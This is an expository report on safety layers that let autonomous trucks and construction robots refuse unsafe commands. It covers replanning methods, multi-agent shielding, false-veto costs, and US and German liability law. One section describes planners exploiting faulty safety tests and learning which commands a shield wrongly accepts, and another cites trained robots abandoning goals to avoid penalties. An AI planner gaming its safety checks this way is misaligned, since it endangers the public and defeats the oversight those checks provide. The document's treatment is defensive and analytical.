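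Penalties are even less reliable when the planner learns by trial and error. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) tested this with pairs of simulated robots that learned to cross grid maps. The robots were trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several machines learn from rewards and penalties in a shared setting. When each robot learned independently, raising the collision penalty did not guarantee collision-free runs, and the robots took longer to reach their targets. On two of the four maps, they learned to give up on the targets to avoid the penalty. A fleet planner could likewise learn to leave difficult loads in the yard.

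### Turning a refusal into a constraint

Logic-based Benders decomposition is a method for treating refusals as hard constraints. It extends a technique from the early 1960s that splits a large problem in two. A master problem makes the main choices, and a subproblem tests whether they work. Hooker (2019), in *Logic-based Benders Decomposition for Large-scale Optimization*, gives the general procedure. For a fleet it would work like this:

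1. The planner finds the cheapest plan that satisfies all its present constraints.
2. Each machine's safety layer tests its part of the plan.
3. If a test fails, the planner adds a constraint, known as a cut, that excludes the failed combination.
4. The planner solves the problem again, and stops when a plan passes every test or no plan is left.

Let $x_{A1}$ be 1 if truck A takes route 1 and 0 if it does not, and define $x_{B2}$ in the same way. After A's refusal, the narrowest possible cut is

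$$x_{A1} + x_{B2} \le 1,$$

which excludes only the plan that failed. The planner's next proposal is A by route 2 and B by route 1, and both trucks accept it.

In a larger fleet, such a narrow cut would be nearly useless. If ten more trucks each had two possible routes, there could be 1,024 plans that send A by route 1 and B by route 2. The planner could propose them one after another, and A would refuse them all. If the planner knows that A is too heavy for the bridge, it can add $x_{A1} = 0$ and remove every one of those plans at once. If it also knows the bridge's limit $L$, it can add

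$$w_i\, x_{i1} \le L \quad \text{for every truck } i,$$

where $w_i$ is the truck's weight. Other overweight trucks then never receive the bad command. Hooker describes this use of reasons as the essence of the method, because the argument that rules out one plan often rules out many others.

The procedure always ends if the planner has a finite number of choices, such as a list of routes. Each rejected plan gives a lower bound on how long the best safe plan will take. In the example, the bound was 140 minutes and the best safe plan took 160, so the bridge limit adds exactly 20 minutes. If the planner runs out of time before the last step, it has a bound but no plan that passed the tests, so the trucks should wait in the yard or follow their fallbacks until it finishes.

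Hooker also recommends putting a simplified version of the subproblem into the master problem. For a fleet, this means giving the planner the recorded weights and posted limits, so the machines have to refuse only commands with problems those records miss. A variant called branch and check tests promising plans during a single search instead of re-solving the whole problem after each failure. It suits cases where planning is much harder than testing. A fleet planner would probably need its own copies of the machines' tests to use it, because asking hundreds of trucks about every candidate plan would be slow.

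Hooker's main example assigns jobs to facilities and schedules them, which resembles fleet planning, but its tests use fixed data. On a road or a building site, the right plan can change while the planner is still searching for it.

### What a veto should tell the planner

If a refusal includes no explanation, the planner can rule out only the refused command. For the planner to do better, the refusal must also include the reason, which other commands that reason rules out, and when the planner may try again.

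| Reason for the veto | What the planner should rule out | When it may try again |
|---|---|---|
| The truck weighs 78,000 pounds and the bridge's posted limit is 75,000 | The bridge, for every truck above the limit | The yard removes part of the load, or the road authority changes the limit |
| A support is missing | Placing the beam, for every robot | A sensor or a person finds the support in place |
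| The truck's load sensor has failed | Roads with weight limits, for this truck | Someone weighs the truck or repairs the sensor |
| An official has closed a road | The road, for every truck | The closure ends |

When a constraint expires, the planner may propose the command again, but the machine still has to test it, so a constraint that expires too early leads to another refusal rather than a collapse. Without an expiry time, a single false veto could become permanent, and a truck that got a faulty reading on Monday would still be avoiding a sound bridge on Friday.

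Applying a constraint too widely can also spread an error. If one truck's camera misreads a bridge's weight-limit sign and the planner applies the false limit to every truck, the whole fleet can no longer use the bridge. The planner should still keep heavy trucks off the bridge until someone has checked the limit, but it should ask a person to check at once because so many routes depend on the answer.

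Bansal and colleagues use a safety layer in a single vehicle to return violated constraints to the planner. They note that these constraints must be in a form the planner can accept. For example, a construction planner that stores only a fixed sequence of steps may be unable to represent "not until the support is up".

Finding another sequence may also be slow. When robots build without scaffolding by holding parts in place for each other, a late part or a changed set-up can disrupt their plan, and calculating a new one by the usual methods causes long delays. In *Learning to Assemble with Alternative Plans*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce alternative plans for such robots during construction, and demonstrated it in simulation and with physical robots. A planner like this could respond to a refused build step while the robot is still holding the beam.

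### Two robots on one floor

A fleet can be unsafe even when each machine's check is correct. Suppose a temporary floor can carry 10 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of one tonne, and two robots weighing 6 kN each are ordered to work there. Each robot compares only its own weight with the limit and accepts, so together they put 12 kN on the floor.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses an abstract example with the same structure. Two machines each choose 0 or 1, and every combination is safe except (1, 1). On the floor, 1 means entering and 0 means staying off. If each robot may enter only when entering is safe whatever the other does, neither may ever enter. This rule prevents a collapse, but it also makes the robots refuse to work there alone, which would be safe. If one robot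 commits to staying off, the other can enter.

A reservation system makes such commitments as the work goes on. Before entering, a robot requests space in the floor's load budget. The software adds the robot's weight, including anything it is carrying, to the loads already on record, and approves the request only if

$$\sum_i w_i \le 10 \text{ kN}.$$

The software has to check the total and record the new load as a single operation. Otherwise, if both robots requested space at the same moment, the software could approve each of them as if the floor were empty. Dividing the budget in advance would avoid this problem, but with 5 kN each, neither robot could enter.

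A total is also a crude measure of what a floor can bear, because bending depends on where the weight sits. Suppose the floor rests on an 8-metre beam that can take 20 kN·m of bending, the amount caused by 10 kN at the middle (10 × 8 / 4). Two 6 kN robots at the middle would cause 24 kN·m. But if they stand 2 metres from opposite ends, the bending is only 6 × 2 = 12 kN·m, the same as for one robot at the middle. This arrangement could pass a joint check, which tests the structure with both robots in position, if the beam's supports and connections can also take the load. The reservation would then have to cover positions as well as weight, so that neither robot could drive to the middle.

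Two robots still need this check when their movements are planned together. In *CAST*, Shaji, Kim and colleagues (2026) planned the movements of two robot arms as if they were one machine. One arm held pieces of timber while the other nailed them into a simple frame of posts and a crossbeam. The planner penalized movements that brought the arms too close together, but Shaji and colleagues state that these penalties encourage clearance and are not hard constraints. A separate safety layer would still have to refuse a plan that included a collision to save movement elsewhere.

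If communication fails, a robot that is not yet on the floor should stay off it, because the robot cannot check what else is there. Permission to enter can expire after a few seconds, but the software should keep counting the weight of a robot on the floor, even if it loses contact, until a sensor or a person confirms that the robot has left.

### One shield or many

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of safety layer a shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared two shield designs for groups of robots. A centralised shield checks all the robots' proposed moves together and, if the combination is unsafe, changes as few of them as possible.

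A centralised shield becomes very hard to compute as the fleet grows. On the grid maps, each robot can stay where it is or move in four directions, so two robots have 25 combinations of moves and ten robots have almost ten million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two robots on these maps.

Their alternative was a set of factored shields, each responsible for one part of the map. A robot needs permission to leave one shield's area and enter the next. If the next shield refuses, the robot stays where it is, so each shield has to allow for robots that try to leave and cannot. On a building site, each floor could have its own shield and load budget, and a robot would keep its place in one floor's budget until it reached the next floor.

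The table shows results from the tests with two robots, using a learning method that accounts for the other robot when their paths conflict. The figures are averages from ten separate training runs.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, centralised shield | Steps, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
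| MIT | 0.90 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

Neither shielded design had any collisions. On every map, the robots needed more steps with factored shields than with a centralised one, partly because they had to wait at borders. In two further tests with four robots, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one test and 14,419 in the other. These results come from small simulated worlds where the shield had accurate information about every robot's position.

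Later work reduces the need for communication. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) gave each car in a simulated line its own shield, which had to keep the car less than 200 metres behind the one in front without touching it. At first, no safe shield existed for most of the cars, because a car hit from behind could no longer control its distance from the one in front. They solved this by building each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind would not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

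With three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres, a centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the centralised computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. One car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the researchers reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten and observed no safety violations.

The guarantees are fixed in advance, so the cars do not have to exchange messages while driving. But people have to choose the guarantees, and each car may rely only on cars earlier in a set order. That order prevents circular reasoning, in which two cars are each considered safe only because of the other. Adalat and colleagues remove the need for an order by testing the whole set of guarantees together, and their software can search for suitable sets. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially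 Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses machines that see only part of their surroundings, and its best combinations of learned behaviour and shield had no collisions.

For a construction fleet, fixed commitments, such as giving each robot its own hours on the floor, suit regular work. Reservations suit work that changes during the day, but they require a reliable network.

### Choosing movements jointly on the road

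*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested joint decisions for road vehicles from different suppliers. In the CoSafe system, automated vehicles send their planned paths to a roadside computer, which predicts collisions, missed stops, deadlocks and unexplained halts. The computer leaves safe vehicles alone and chooses new paths for the others jointly so that the paths do not conflict. If it finds no suitable combination, it tells them all to brake.

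The tests used 46 simulated routes with two to eight automated vehicles and ordinary traffic. The next table compares ways of choosing the new paths when every automated vehicle used the TCP driving system. A route counts as fully successful if the vehicles finish it without a violation.

| How the system chose new paths | Collisions | Deadlocks | Unexplained halts | Fully successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
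| No intervention | 21 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Best path for each vehicle separately | 82 | 1 | 0 | 48% |
| Fixed order of priority | 18 | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| Random waiting | 26 | 8 | 6 | 63% |
| Joint choice (CoSafe) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

Choosing each machine's new path separately caused almost four times as many collisions as no intervention. Each path looked good by itself but conflicted with others. This is the shared-floor problem in traffic. It is strong evidence against assuming that correcting each machine independently will make the fleet safe.

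Vehicles that act cautiously on their own can block each other. Wang and colleagues also tested ARGUS, an existing safety system that takes over one vehicle at a time. When used with a driving system called VAD, it cut collisions from 133 to 26 but raised deadlocks from 1 to 16, because vehicles stopped for each other. CoSafe had 6 collisions and 5 deadlocks. Most of those deadlocks involved vehicles already too close to pass each other, which CoSafe could not resolve because it cannot tell a vehicle to reverse.

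CoSafe still reduced collisions, from 51 to 9, when three driving systems shared the road. This matters for fleets like the one in the Swedish design, where trucks may come from several suppliers. CoSafe also intervened unnecessarily at times. On average across the study's seven driving systems, for about one intervention in six, the matching run without CoSafe had no violation in the next three seconds.

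Wang and colleagues also disrupted the messages from the roadside computer. With TCP, collisions rose from 2 to 5 when messages arrived a quarter of a second late, to 6 when they arrived half a second late, and to 3 when 30% of them were lost. Without CoSafe, there were 21 collisions. A vehicle that received no message followed its own plan, which is a reasonable default for a car that can see and brake for itself but would be wrong for a robot waiting to enter a shared floor.

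### Local rules instead of a planner

Robots can also coordinate through the structure they are building. In the TERMES system, small robots carry bricks and climb on the bricks already in place. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal described the system in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014) and demonstrated it with three robots.

Before work starts, software converts the design into a map of one-way paths and sends it to every robot. Each robot follows the paths and decides by itself where to leave its brick. It adds a brick only if the heights of the neighbouring stacks meet conditions that prevent steps too high for a robot to climb and gaps too narrow for a robot to fit a brick into later. The robots need no central schedule and don't have to tell each other what they have built, because each one can sense the bricks around it. If a robot breaks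 down off the paths, the others can carry on.

These rules are built-in vetoes. A robot that reaches a spot where a brick would block later work moves on and tries elsewhere, so its refusal does not require a new plan. The one-way paths also prevent robots from meeting head-on. The rules keep the structure climbable and buildable but do not account for its loads. They work for solid stacks of identical bricks, but a robot placing concrete beams would also need the equilibrium tests described earlier. *Assembly Order Planning for Modular Structures by Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) takes a more centralized approach, calculating a build plan for a NASA system whose robots also move over what they build.

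### Deadlock and endless replanning

A deadlock can occur even when every veto is correct. Suppose a 6 kN robot is on the 10 kN floor, holding up a beam. It refuses to leave because the beam would fall. A second 6 kN robot has the bolts that would secure the beam, but it refuses to enter because their combined weight would be 12 kN.

CoSafe's method for finding deadlocks could detect this. It draws an arrow from each stalled vehicle to whatever is blocking it and looks for a loop. When Wang and colleagues switched off the checks for deadlocks and unexplained halts in the tests with TCP, collisions stayed at 2 but deadlocks rose from 1 to 9, because preventing collisions had left vehicles blocking each other and the system no longer detected it.

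On the floor, detecting a conflict after a robot has lifted a beam would come too late to help much, because the robot cannot simply release its reservation as a waiting truck could. The planner should reserve space for both the robot that lifts the beam and the one that bolts it before the lift begins. If the floor cannot carry both, the planner has to use a lighter robot for the bolts or have a crew prop the floor first.

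Replanning can also continue indefinitely. If a constraint expires every ten minutes while the bridge limit stays the same, the planner may propose the same route 48 times in an eight-hour day and receive 48 refusals. It is better for the constraint to expire when the limit or the truck's weight changes. A planner may also keep switching two trucks between routes as small changes in traffic make one plan slightly faster, then the other. Hooker's proof that the search ends does not cover this, because the problem keeps changing.

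CoSafe prevents similar switching by storing which vehicle should yield to which. A fleet planner could keep its current plan unless a new one saves at least, say, ten minutes. That rule should apply only when both plans are safe, since a new veto has to take effect immediately. After a few failed attempts to find a plan, the planner should refer the problem to a person.

### One error, many refusals

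False vetoes are hardest to manage when they share a cause. Suppose 60 trucks cross a bridge each day, and a map update wrongly lowers the bridge's weight limit. All 60 refuse to cross that day. One such error every 60 days would add only one false veto a day to the long-run average, but staff would have to handle all 60 on the same day. The peak workload matters more than the average, as it did in the San Francisco blackout.

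The planner can reduce the peak by testing the day's routes against each map update before any truck leaves. If an update lowers the limit on one bridge and 60 routes fail there, a person can call the road authority to check. The trucks should obey the lower limit until the authority answers, because the change may be genuine. If an update raises a limit, the planner can keep the old one until the change is confirmed, since using a lower limit for a few hours causes only detours.

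The planner should also group refusals by reason and place, since 60 refusals based on the same map file are no stronger evidence than one. Staff can then handle one faulty map entry instead of 60 separate calls.

### Planners that exploit a faulty test

A planner that searches hard for efficient plans tends to find weaknesses in the safety tests. Suppose the floor can carry 10 kN but the safety layer wrongly allows 10.5 kN. If the planner's orders produced total loads spread evenly between 4 and 12 kN, only about 6% of them would fall between the true limit and the wrong one. But a planner that tries to put as much equipment on the floor as the test allows would repeatedly choose loads close to 10.5 kN. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the error makes the dangerous plans look like the best ones.

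Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a safety layer misses 1% of bad commands and the errors are independent, a planner that submits 100 slightly different versions of a bad command has a

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of getting at least one accepted. Real errors are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much lower or, if the planner learns which versions pass, higher.

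A planner can learn during training which commands the shield will reject. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' experiments, a robot received a penalty whenever the shield corrected its move. The penalty encourages the robot to propose moves that the shield accepts, which is useful when the shield is right. But if the shield wrongly accepts a command and the harm rarely shows up during training, the planner has little reason to avoid that command.

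Hiding the limits from the planner would prevent some of this, but the planner needs them to find better plans. The operator can instead add a margin to each limit, cap the number of attempts, and run a slower, independent test on some of the accepted commands. It is a warning sign when many accepted commands fall just inside a limit, because a small error in the test would affect many of them.

### Eight hundred false vetoes a day

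A false-veto rate that looks low in a simulation can overwhelm a fleet's staff. If 200 trucks each receive 50 lawful and safe commands a day, a false-veto rate of 0.08 gives

$$200 \times 50 \times 0.08 = 800$$

false vetoes a day. If a person needs three minutes to deal with each one, that is 40 hours of work. The rate comes from Tsai and Hariri's simulation with a horizon of four steps, and the other numbers are assumptions. Rates at their other horizons would give between 100 and 1,100 false vetoes. The simulated commands were also driving decisions on a highway, so the rate for whole routes could be very different.

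Bad commands are probably much rarer than good ones, which makes a low false-veto rate even more important. If 10 of the fleet's 10,000 daily commands are bad, a safety layer that catches 9 of them but has a false-veto rate of 0.08 also refuses about 799 good commands. Only about one refusal in 90 is then correct. For half the refusals to be correct, the false-veto rate would have to fall to about 0.0009.

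Reducing the delay from each false veto is better than loosening the tests, which would let more bad commands through. In the two-truck example, a refusal causes 70 minutes of delay if truck A has to cope alone and 20 if the planner replans both trucks. Suppose the operator considers a missed veto as bad as 20,000 minutes of delay. Under the formula for weighing the two kinds of error, truck A should refuse when the chance of a violation is above 0.35% without replanning, and above 0.10% with it. Good replanning therefore justifies stricter vetoes. The planner must not recover the lost minutes with a schedule that requires speeding, as the next section explains.

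To judge whether this balance is right, an operator needs at least these measurements:

| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| False-veto rate for each type of command | People review a random sample of refusals and count the lawful, safe commands issued |
| Missed-veto rate | A slower, independent test checks a random sample of accepted commands |
| Minutes lost per veto | Compare the fleet's total time with and without the refused command |
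| Time to a new plan | Record the time from each refusal to the next accepted command |
| Repeated vetoes | Count refusals with the same reason and place |
| Largest group of vetoes | Find the most refusals from one cause in any hour |
| Margins of accepted commands | Record how far each one is from the limit |
| Overrides | Record who overrode each veto and whether the veto was right |
| Deadlocks | Count them and record how long each takes to clear |

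The missed-veto rate is the hardest to measure, because nothing may go wrong when a truck crosses a weak bridge once. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted command in 1,000 is bad, an operator has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen accepted commands and find no errors. A fleet of 200 trucks would issue that many in less than a day. A site whose robots place 20 beams a day would need 150 working days, so its operator would also have to test the safety layer in simulation with deliberately bad commands.

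## Who answers for a refusal on the road

US law already protects human truck drivers who refuse some trips. Under section 31105 of Title 49 of the United States Code, an employer may not dismiss or discipline a driver for refusing a trip that would break a federal safety rule. The same protection applies if the driver reasonably fears serious injury because the vehicle is in a dangerous condition and has first asked the employer to fix it. Refusing to cross a bridge in an overweight truck would normally be protected on the first ground, because a federal regulation requires commercial truck drivers to obey the law of the place they are driving in.

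The first ground does not cover honest mistakes. In *Koch Foods v. Secretary of Labor* (2013), a federal appeals court held that this ground applies only if the trip would actually have broken a rule. A driver who misread a sign and refused a lawful trip would need another defence, so the driver bears most of the risk of a mistaken refusal.

Two federal regulations restrict pressure on drivers to accept unsafe orders. Section 390.6 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids carriers, shippers, receivers and freight brokers from coercing a driver into breaking safety rules, for instance by threatening to withhold work after the driver has objected. Section 392.6 forbids carriers from scheduling a run that a truck could finish on time only by speeding.

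### What remains when the cab is empty

The coercion rule protects a driver who has objected, so it has little effect when a truck has no driver. A shipper could threaten to move its freight to another carrier unless the first carrier loosened its safety layer, without coercing any driver. A separate rule, section 390.13, still forbids anyone to encourage or require a carrier to break the safety regulations, but it would be hard to apply before an unlawful trip took place.

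Section 31105 still covers mechanics, freight handlers and others whose work for a carrier directly affects truck safety, so a yard worker who reports an overloaded truck is protected. An engineer who objects to a weaker safety layer may not be protected if they work for a separate software company. If a company thinks its software refuses too many commands, it can change the thresholds until the refusals stop.

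The rule on schedules, section 392.6, does not mention a driver, so it applies in full. Suppose a truck has 110 miles to cover on roads with a 55 mph limit, and the planner has allowed 130 minutes. A refusal then delays the truck by 20 minutes. If the planner keeps the old arrival time, the truck has to average 60 mph to meet it. On the rule's wording, the carrier breaks it by scheduling that run, even if the truck's safety layer holds it to 55 mph and it arrives late. The planner has to make the arrival time at least 10 minutes later.

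No court appears to have ruled yet on a driverless truck's refusal of a command. For now, responsibility depends on the wording of statutes and regulations, which differ from state to state.

### A ticket in Texas, a notice in California

Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry freight in the state without a human driver, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The law treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged, but police issue any traffic citation to the company that holds the authorisation. The previous law treated the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic citations. A carrier that runs another company's driving system under its own authorisation may therefore receive tickets that would once have gone to the supplier.

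TxDMV's handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), differs from the statute in describing the operator as whoever causes the driving system to engage. An officer could take that to mean the dispatcher who started the trip. The statute takes precedence over the handout, and the authorisation holder gets the ticket under either description.

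In California, an officer may issue the manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance for an alleged traffic violation. The manufacturer can be the company that built the vehicle or the one that added the driving system. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer requests a priority review because the driving looked dangerous. A manufacturer that misses either deadline can lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

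These notices began on 1 July 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the procedure could not begin until the department had issued regulations for it. The department adopted them in April 2026 and set the July start date. The California Assembly gives the date as 1 January 2026, but the statute contains no such date.

A notice is weaker than a ticket, although the California DMV announced the procedure as a way for police to "cite" companies. The California Assembly notes that a notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose a licence. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a notice also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the truck or hands it to the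 manufacturer's staff, and the DMV relies on the manufacturer to pass it on.

The risk of losing its permit gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to take notices seriously. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department said it would investigate after a notice and might restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer could not fix the problem. The department can now limit the number of vehicles, limit where and when they run, or require a person on board. Before April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency crews in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. A regulator is more likely to use a penalty that fits a modest problem than one that closes a business.

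### A correct veto that delays the freight

Suppose that, before leaving the casting yard, the heavy truck refuses to cross the weak bridge, and its beams reach the site 20 minutes late. The truck has broken no traffic law, so the police have nothing to cite and a regulator has nothing to correct. Nobody has an injury to sue over. The only loss is the delay, and the contracts determine who bears it.

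A haul across state lines usually comes under the Carmack Amendment, a federal law that makes carriers liable for actual loss or damage to goods. Courts have applied it to losses from unreasonable delay, but a standard bill of lading requires reasonable dispatch, not arrival at an exact time. State contract law normally governs a short trip within one state. In both cases, the parties can agree on a charge for late delivery.

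Suppose the site charges $600 an hour for an idle crane and its crew. The 20-minute delay costs $200. If the planner ignores the veto and leaves the truck to find its own route, as in the earlier example with two trucks, the delay is 70 minutes and costs $700. The party that runs the planner should pay, because it issued the unlawful command and can correct the data behind it. A contract that charges the carrier for every late load, whatever the reason, would reward the carrier for weakening its safety layer. Section 390.6 was written to prevent similar pressure on drivers, but here the pressure is to change a software setting.

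California also limits how the planner may recover the time. A driverless truck may take an alternate route, outside its specified ones, only when it has to keep moving for safety, and the California DMV expressly rules out doing so for a commercial reason. The planner can therefore switch to the longer road to the site only if it is already a specified route. Otherwise the truck has to stay in the yard, however much the delay costs. An operator should obtain approval for the likely detours before the first load leaves.

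### A false veto that causes a crash or a blockage

In October 2021, a faulty self-check appears to have caused a test car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai to hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. According to the California Assembly, the driving system shut itself down and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The state quickly withdrew the company's permit for driverless testing, and the company recalled three vehicles to correct the code. The check stopped the whole driving system instead of vetoing one command, but the case shows how a safety check can cause a crash.

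An autonomous truck may refuse to continue and stop in its lane because its camera misread a bridge sign. If stopping there is an offence, Texas police can ticket the authorisation holder and California police can send the manufacturer a notice. The refusal is not a defence by itself, because traffic law applies to where the truck stopped, whatever the reason.

TxDMV is unlikely to act on a blockage unless the driving has caused or could cause serious bodily injury, and many blockages would not meet that test. California's DMV can restrict a fleet on lesser grounds, and it will learn of the worst blockages through the immobilisation reports described earlier. It can also demand details of any incident, including the software version and the cause. If the same version produces false vetoes at several bridges, those details would support restricting operations on those roads while the rest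 of the fleet keeps working.

A person hurt in a rear-end collision could sue several parties. The following driver had a duty to keep a safe distance, but a needless stop in a traffic lane can be negligent too. The injured person could also sue the carrier over how it ran the truck and the maker of the driving system over a defective design. In Texas, a design-defect claim requires evidence of a safer alternative design. A system that repeats its route check before the last turn-off might qualify, because the truck could then refuse the bridge without stopping in the road.

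A Texas jury divides responsibility in percentages. Suppose a passenger in the following car is hurt, and the jury assigns 60% to the maker, 25% to the car's driver and 15% to the carrier. A defendant that is more than 50% responsible may have to pay all the recoverable damages, so the maker might pay the full amount and then seek contributions from the others.

The carrier would normally bear the contractual cost of a delay from a false veto, and it might recover that cost from the supplier. This is fair in a single case but can distort the safety layer. Suppose an unlawful crossing is 999 times as bad as a needless detour. The safety layer should then refuse when the chance of a violation is above 0.1%, according to the formula used for weighing the two kinds of error. If insurers and the public would absorb nine-tenths of the harm from the crossing, the carrier's own loss is only 99.9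 times the cost of the detour. Its cheapest threshold becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99.9} \approx 1\%,$$

which is ten times as lax. Contracts that penalise false vetoes need a matching penalty for missed ones, or a regulator has to set the threshold.

### A missed veto

Suppose the planner sends a 78,000-pound truck over a bridge with a posted limit of 75,000 pounds, and the safety layer accepts the command. The bridge holds, and an officer weighs the truck on the far side.

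In Texas, the authorisation holder receives the citation, and on the wording of the statute this should be so even if it did not choose the route. The holder might object that the statutory driving task leaves out destinations and waypoints, but the rule on citations does not mention the driving task. It covers any violation of traffic or motor vehicle law "related to the vehicle". The Texas Legislature also requires every automated vehicle to be capable of complying with traffic law, with no exception for routes.

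The state's exception for driverless trucks also leaves weight limits in force. It removes only the commercial-vehicle rules that by their nature reasonably apply to a human driver alone, and a bridge's weight limit applies to the truck.

Excluding waypoints does not send the ticket to the planner's owner either. If the contractor runs the planner and a separate carrier holds the authorisation, the carrier receives the ticket and has to recover the fine through its contract. Police therefore do not have to investigate which company's software chose the road, and the carrier has a reason to fit a safety layer that tests routes. But a contractor that knew of the new limit and never entered it faces no ticket, even if its planner sends five carriers' trucks over the same bridge.

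California closes more of this gap. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also excludes trip scheduling, destinations and waypoints from the driving task, and a manufacturer's promise that its system obeys the law covers only that task. But the operational design domain for heavy trucks includes the rule that keeps them to legal routes. A truck on the weak bridge has therefore left that domain, no matter who picked the road, and the department can demand that the manufacturer explain why.

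The manufacturer must also certify that it has a process for continually updating its maps and that its vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against false control commands. If a vehicle failed to refuse the crossing because of an outdated limit or a forged order, the department can ask whether those certifications were true. Incorrect information in a permit application is itself a ground for suspension.

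TxDMV would have difficulty acting on a single crossing. The truck was 4% over the limit and nobody was hurt, so the department would have to show that serious injury was likely. Even then, it must first give the company notice and time to correct the fault. If it then suspends the authorisation, the company can ask for a review and then a hearing. The suspension ends automatically if the hearing isn't held within 60 days of the department's final determination. These steps protect a company from a hasty decision, but a fleet could collect a series of overweight tickets before the state restricted it.

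If the bridge had failed, the main question would be compensation. Injured people and the road authority could claim against the carrier, the maker of the driving system and the planner's owner. The waypoint exclusion might matter more than it does for the ticket, because the maker could argue that its product was never meant to judge routes. That argument would be weak if the truck's camera had read the sign and the software had not acted on it. Federal rules require $750,000 of liability coverage for most interstate carriers of ordinary freight, while California requires $5 million from the manufacturer. The damages from a bridge collapse could exceed both amounts.

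A missed veto can also delay the freight. Police may hold an overweight truck until the carrier removes the excess load, which takes far longer than a detour. The contract should treat that delay differently from one caused by a correct veto, because a missed veto means both the planner and the safety layer failed.

### A veto that a person overrules

California distinguishes between remote assistants and remote drivers, and the distinction determines who can overrule a truck. A remote assistant can give the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, and can tell it to stop safely, but may not drive it. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. The DMV requires remote drivers to have a permit and training for the task.

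A new goal from a remote assistant is another command, which the truck can test and refuse again. Suppose a heavy truck refuses to cross a bridge because it has no record of the contractor's permit. The assistant can correct the error by sending the permit, and the truck crosses once the safety layer has verified it. If the truck still refuses, a remote driver could drive it across anyway, provided the system allows that.

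Dispatching counts as remote operations support in California only when a human does it. The definition covers a dispatcher who types in a route but not fleet-planning software that issues the same route automatically. The regulations restrict the software's choice of route only through the permit's limits on where the truck may go.

Remote driving changes who answers for a traffic offence. A California notice applies only if the autonomous technology was engaged, and the officer has to confirm that on the form. However, an officer beside an empty cab cannot see whether the technology or a remote driver was in control. If a remote driver was steering, the notice would probably be the wrong document, and that person could be answerable as the driver.

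Texas law is less clear about remote drivers because it defines a human driver as a person *in* the vehicle. If the driving system stays engaged while someone sends it advice remotely, the system is still the operator and the authorisation holder gets the ticket. If that person has switched the system off to steer, this rule no longer applies and the law provides no clear replacement.

The company could lose its permit or authorisation if its staff repeatedly overruled correct vetoes and put people in danger. In a civil case, an employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work. A remote driver who crossed the weak bridge to save time would expose the employer to the same claims as a driver in the cab would. A contractor that demanded the crossing might share the blame.

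The older protections may apply again here. Federal rules define a driver as anyone who operates a commercial vehicle, so a remote driver who refuses to cross the bridge has a good argument for protection from dismissal and coercion. A remote assistant who refuses to approve the crossing has a weaker argument, because giving advice may not count as operating the truck. Legislators could remove the doubt by extending the protections to anyone who can approve a vehicle's movements.

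Fatigue and workload affect the quality of these decisions. Remote drivers of heavy trucks in California must follow the federal limits on working hours, which allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period. According to the California Assembly, they and remote assistants may work outside the United States because the department accepts foreign driving licences. Remote staff may never have driven on the road in question, so an operator should give them the local rule and the reason for the veto.

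### When the vehicle has the last word

German law divides the decision between the vehicle and a person. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act covers driverless vehicles that operate in approved areas under a human technical supervisor. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Section 1f requires the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre and release it if the data are sufficient and it would not endanger road safety.

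The truck stuck behind a broken-down van could use this procedure. It would stop, propose crossing the solid line, and wait for the supervisor to approve. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, so the law depends on the vehicle being able to stop safely by itself before anyone responds.

The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that comes from the supervisor. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. A minor breach of traffic law alone is not grounds for refusal, so a supervisor can approve crossing a painted line. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle, but doing so does not force it to perform the refused manoeuvre.

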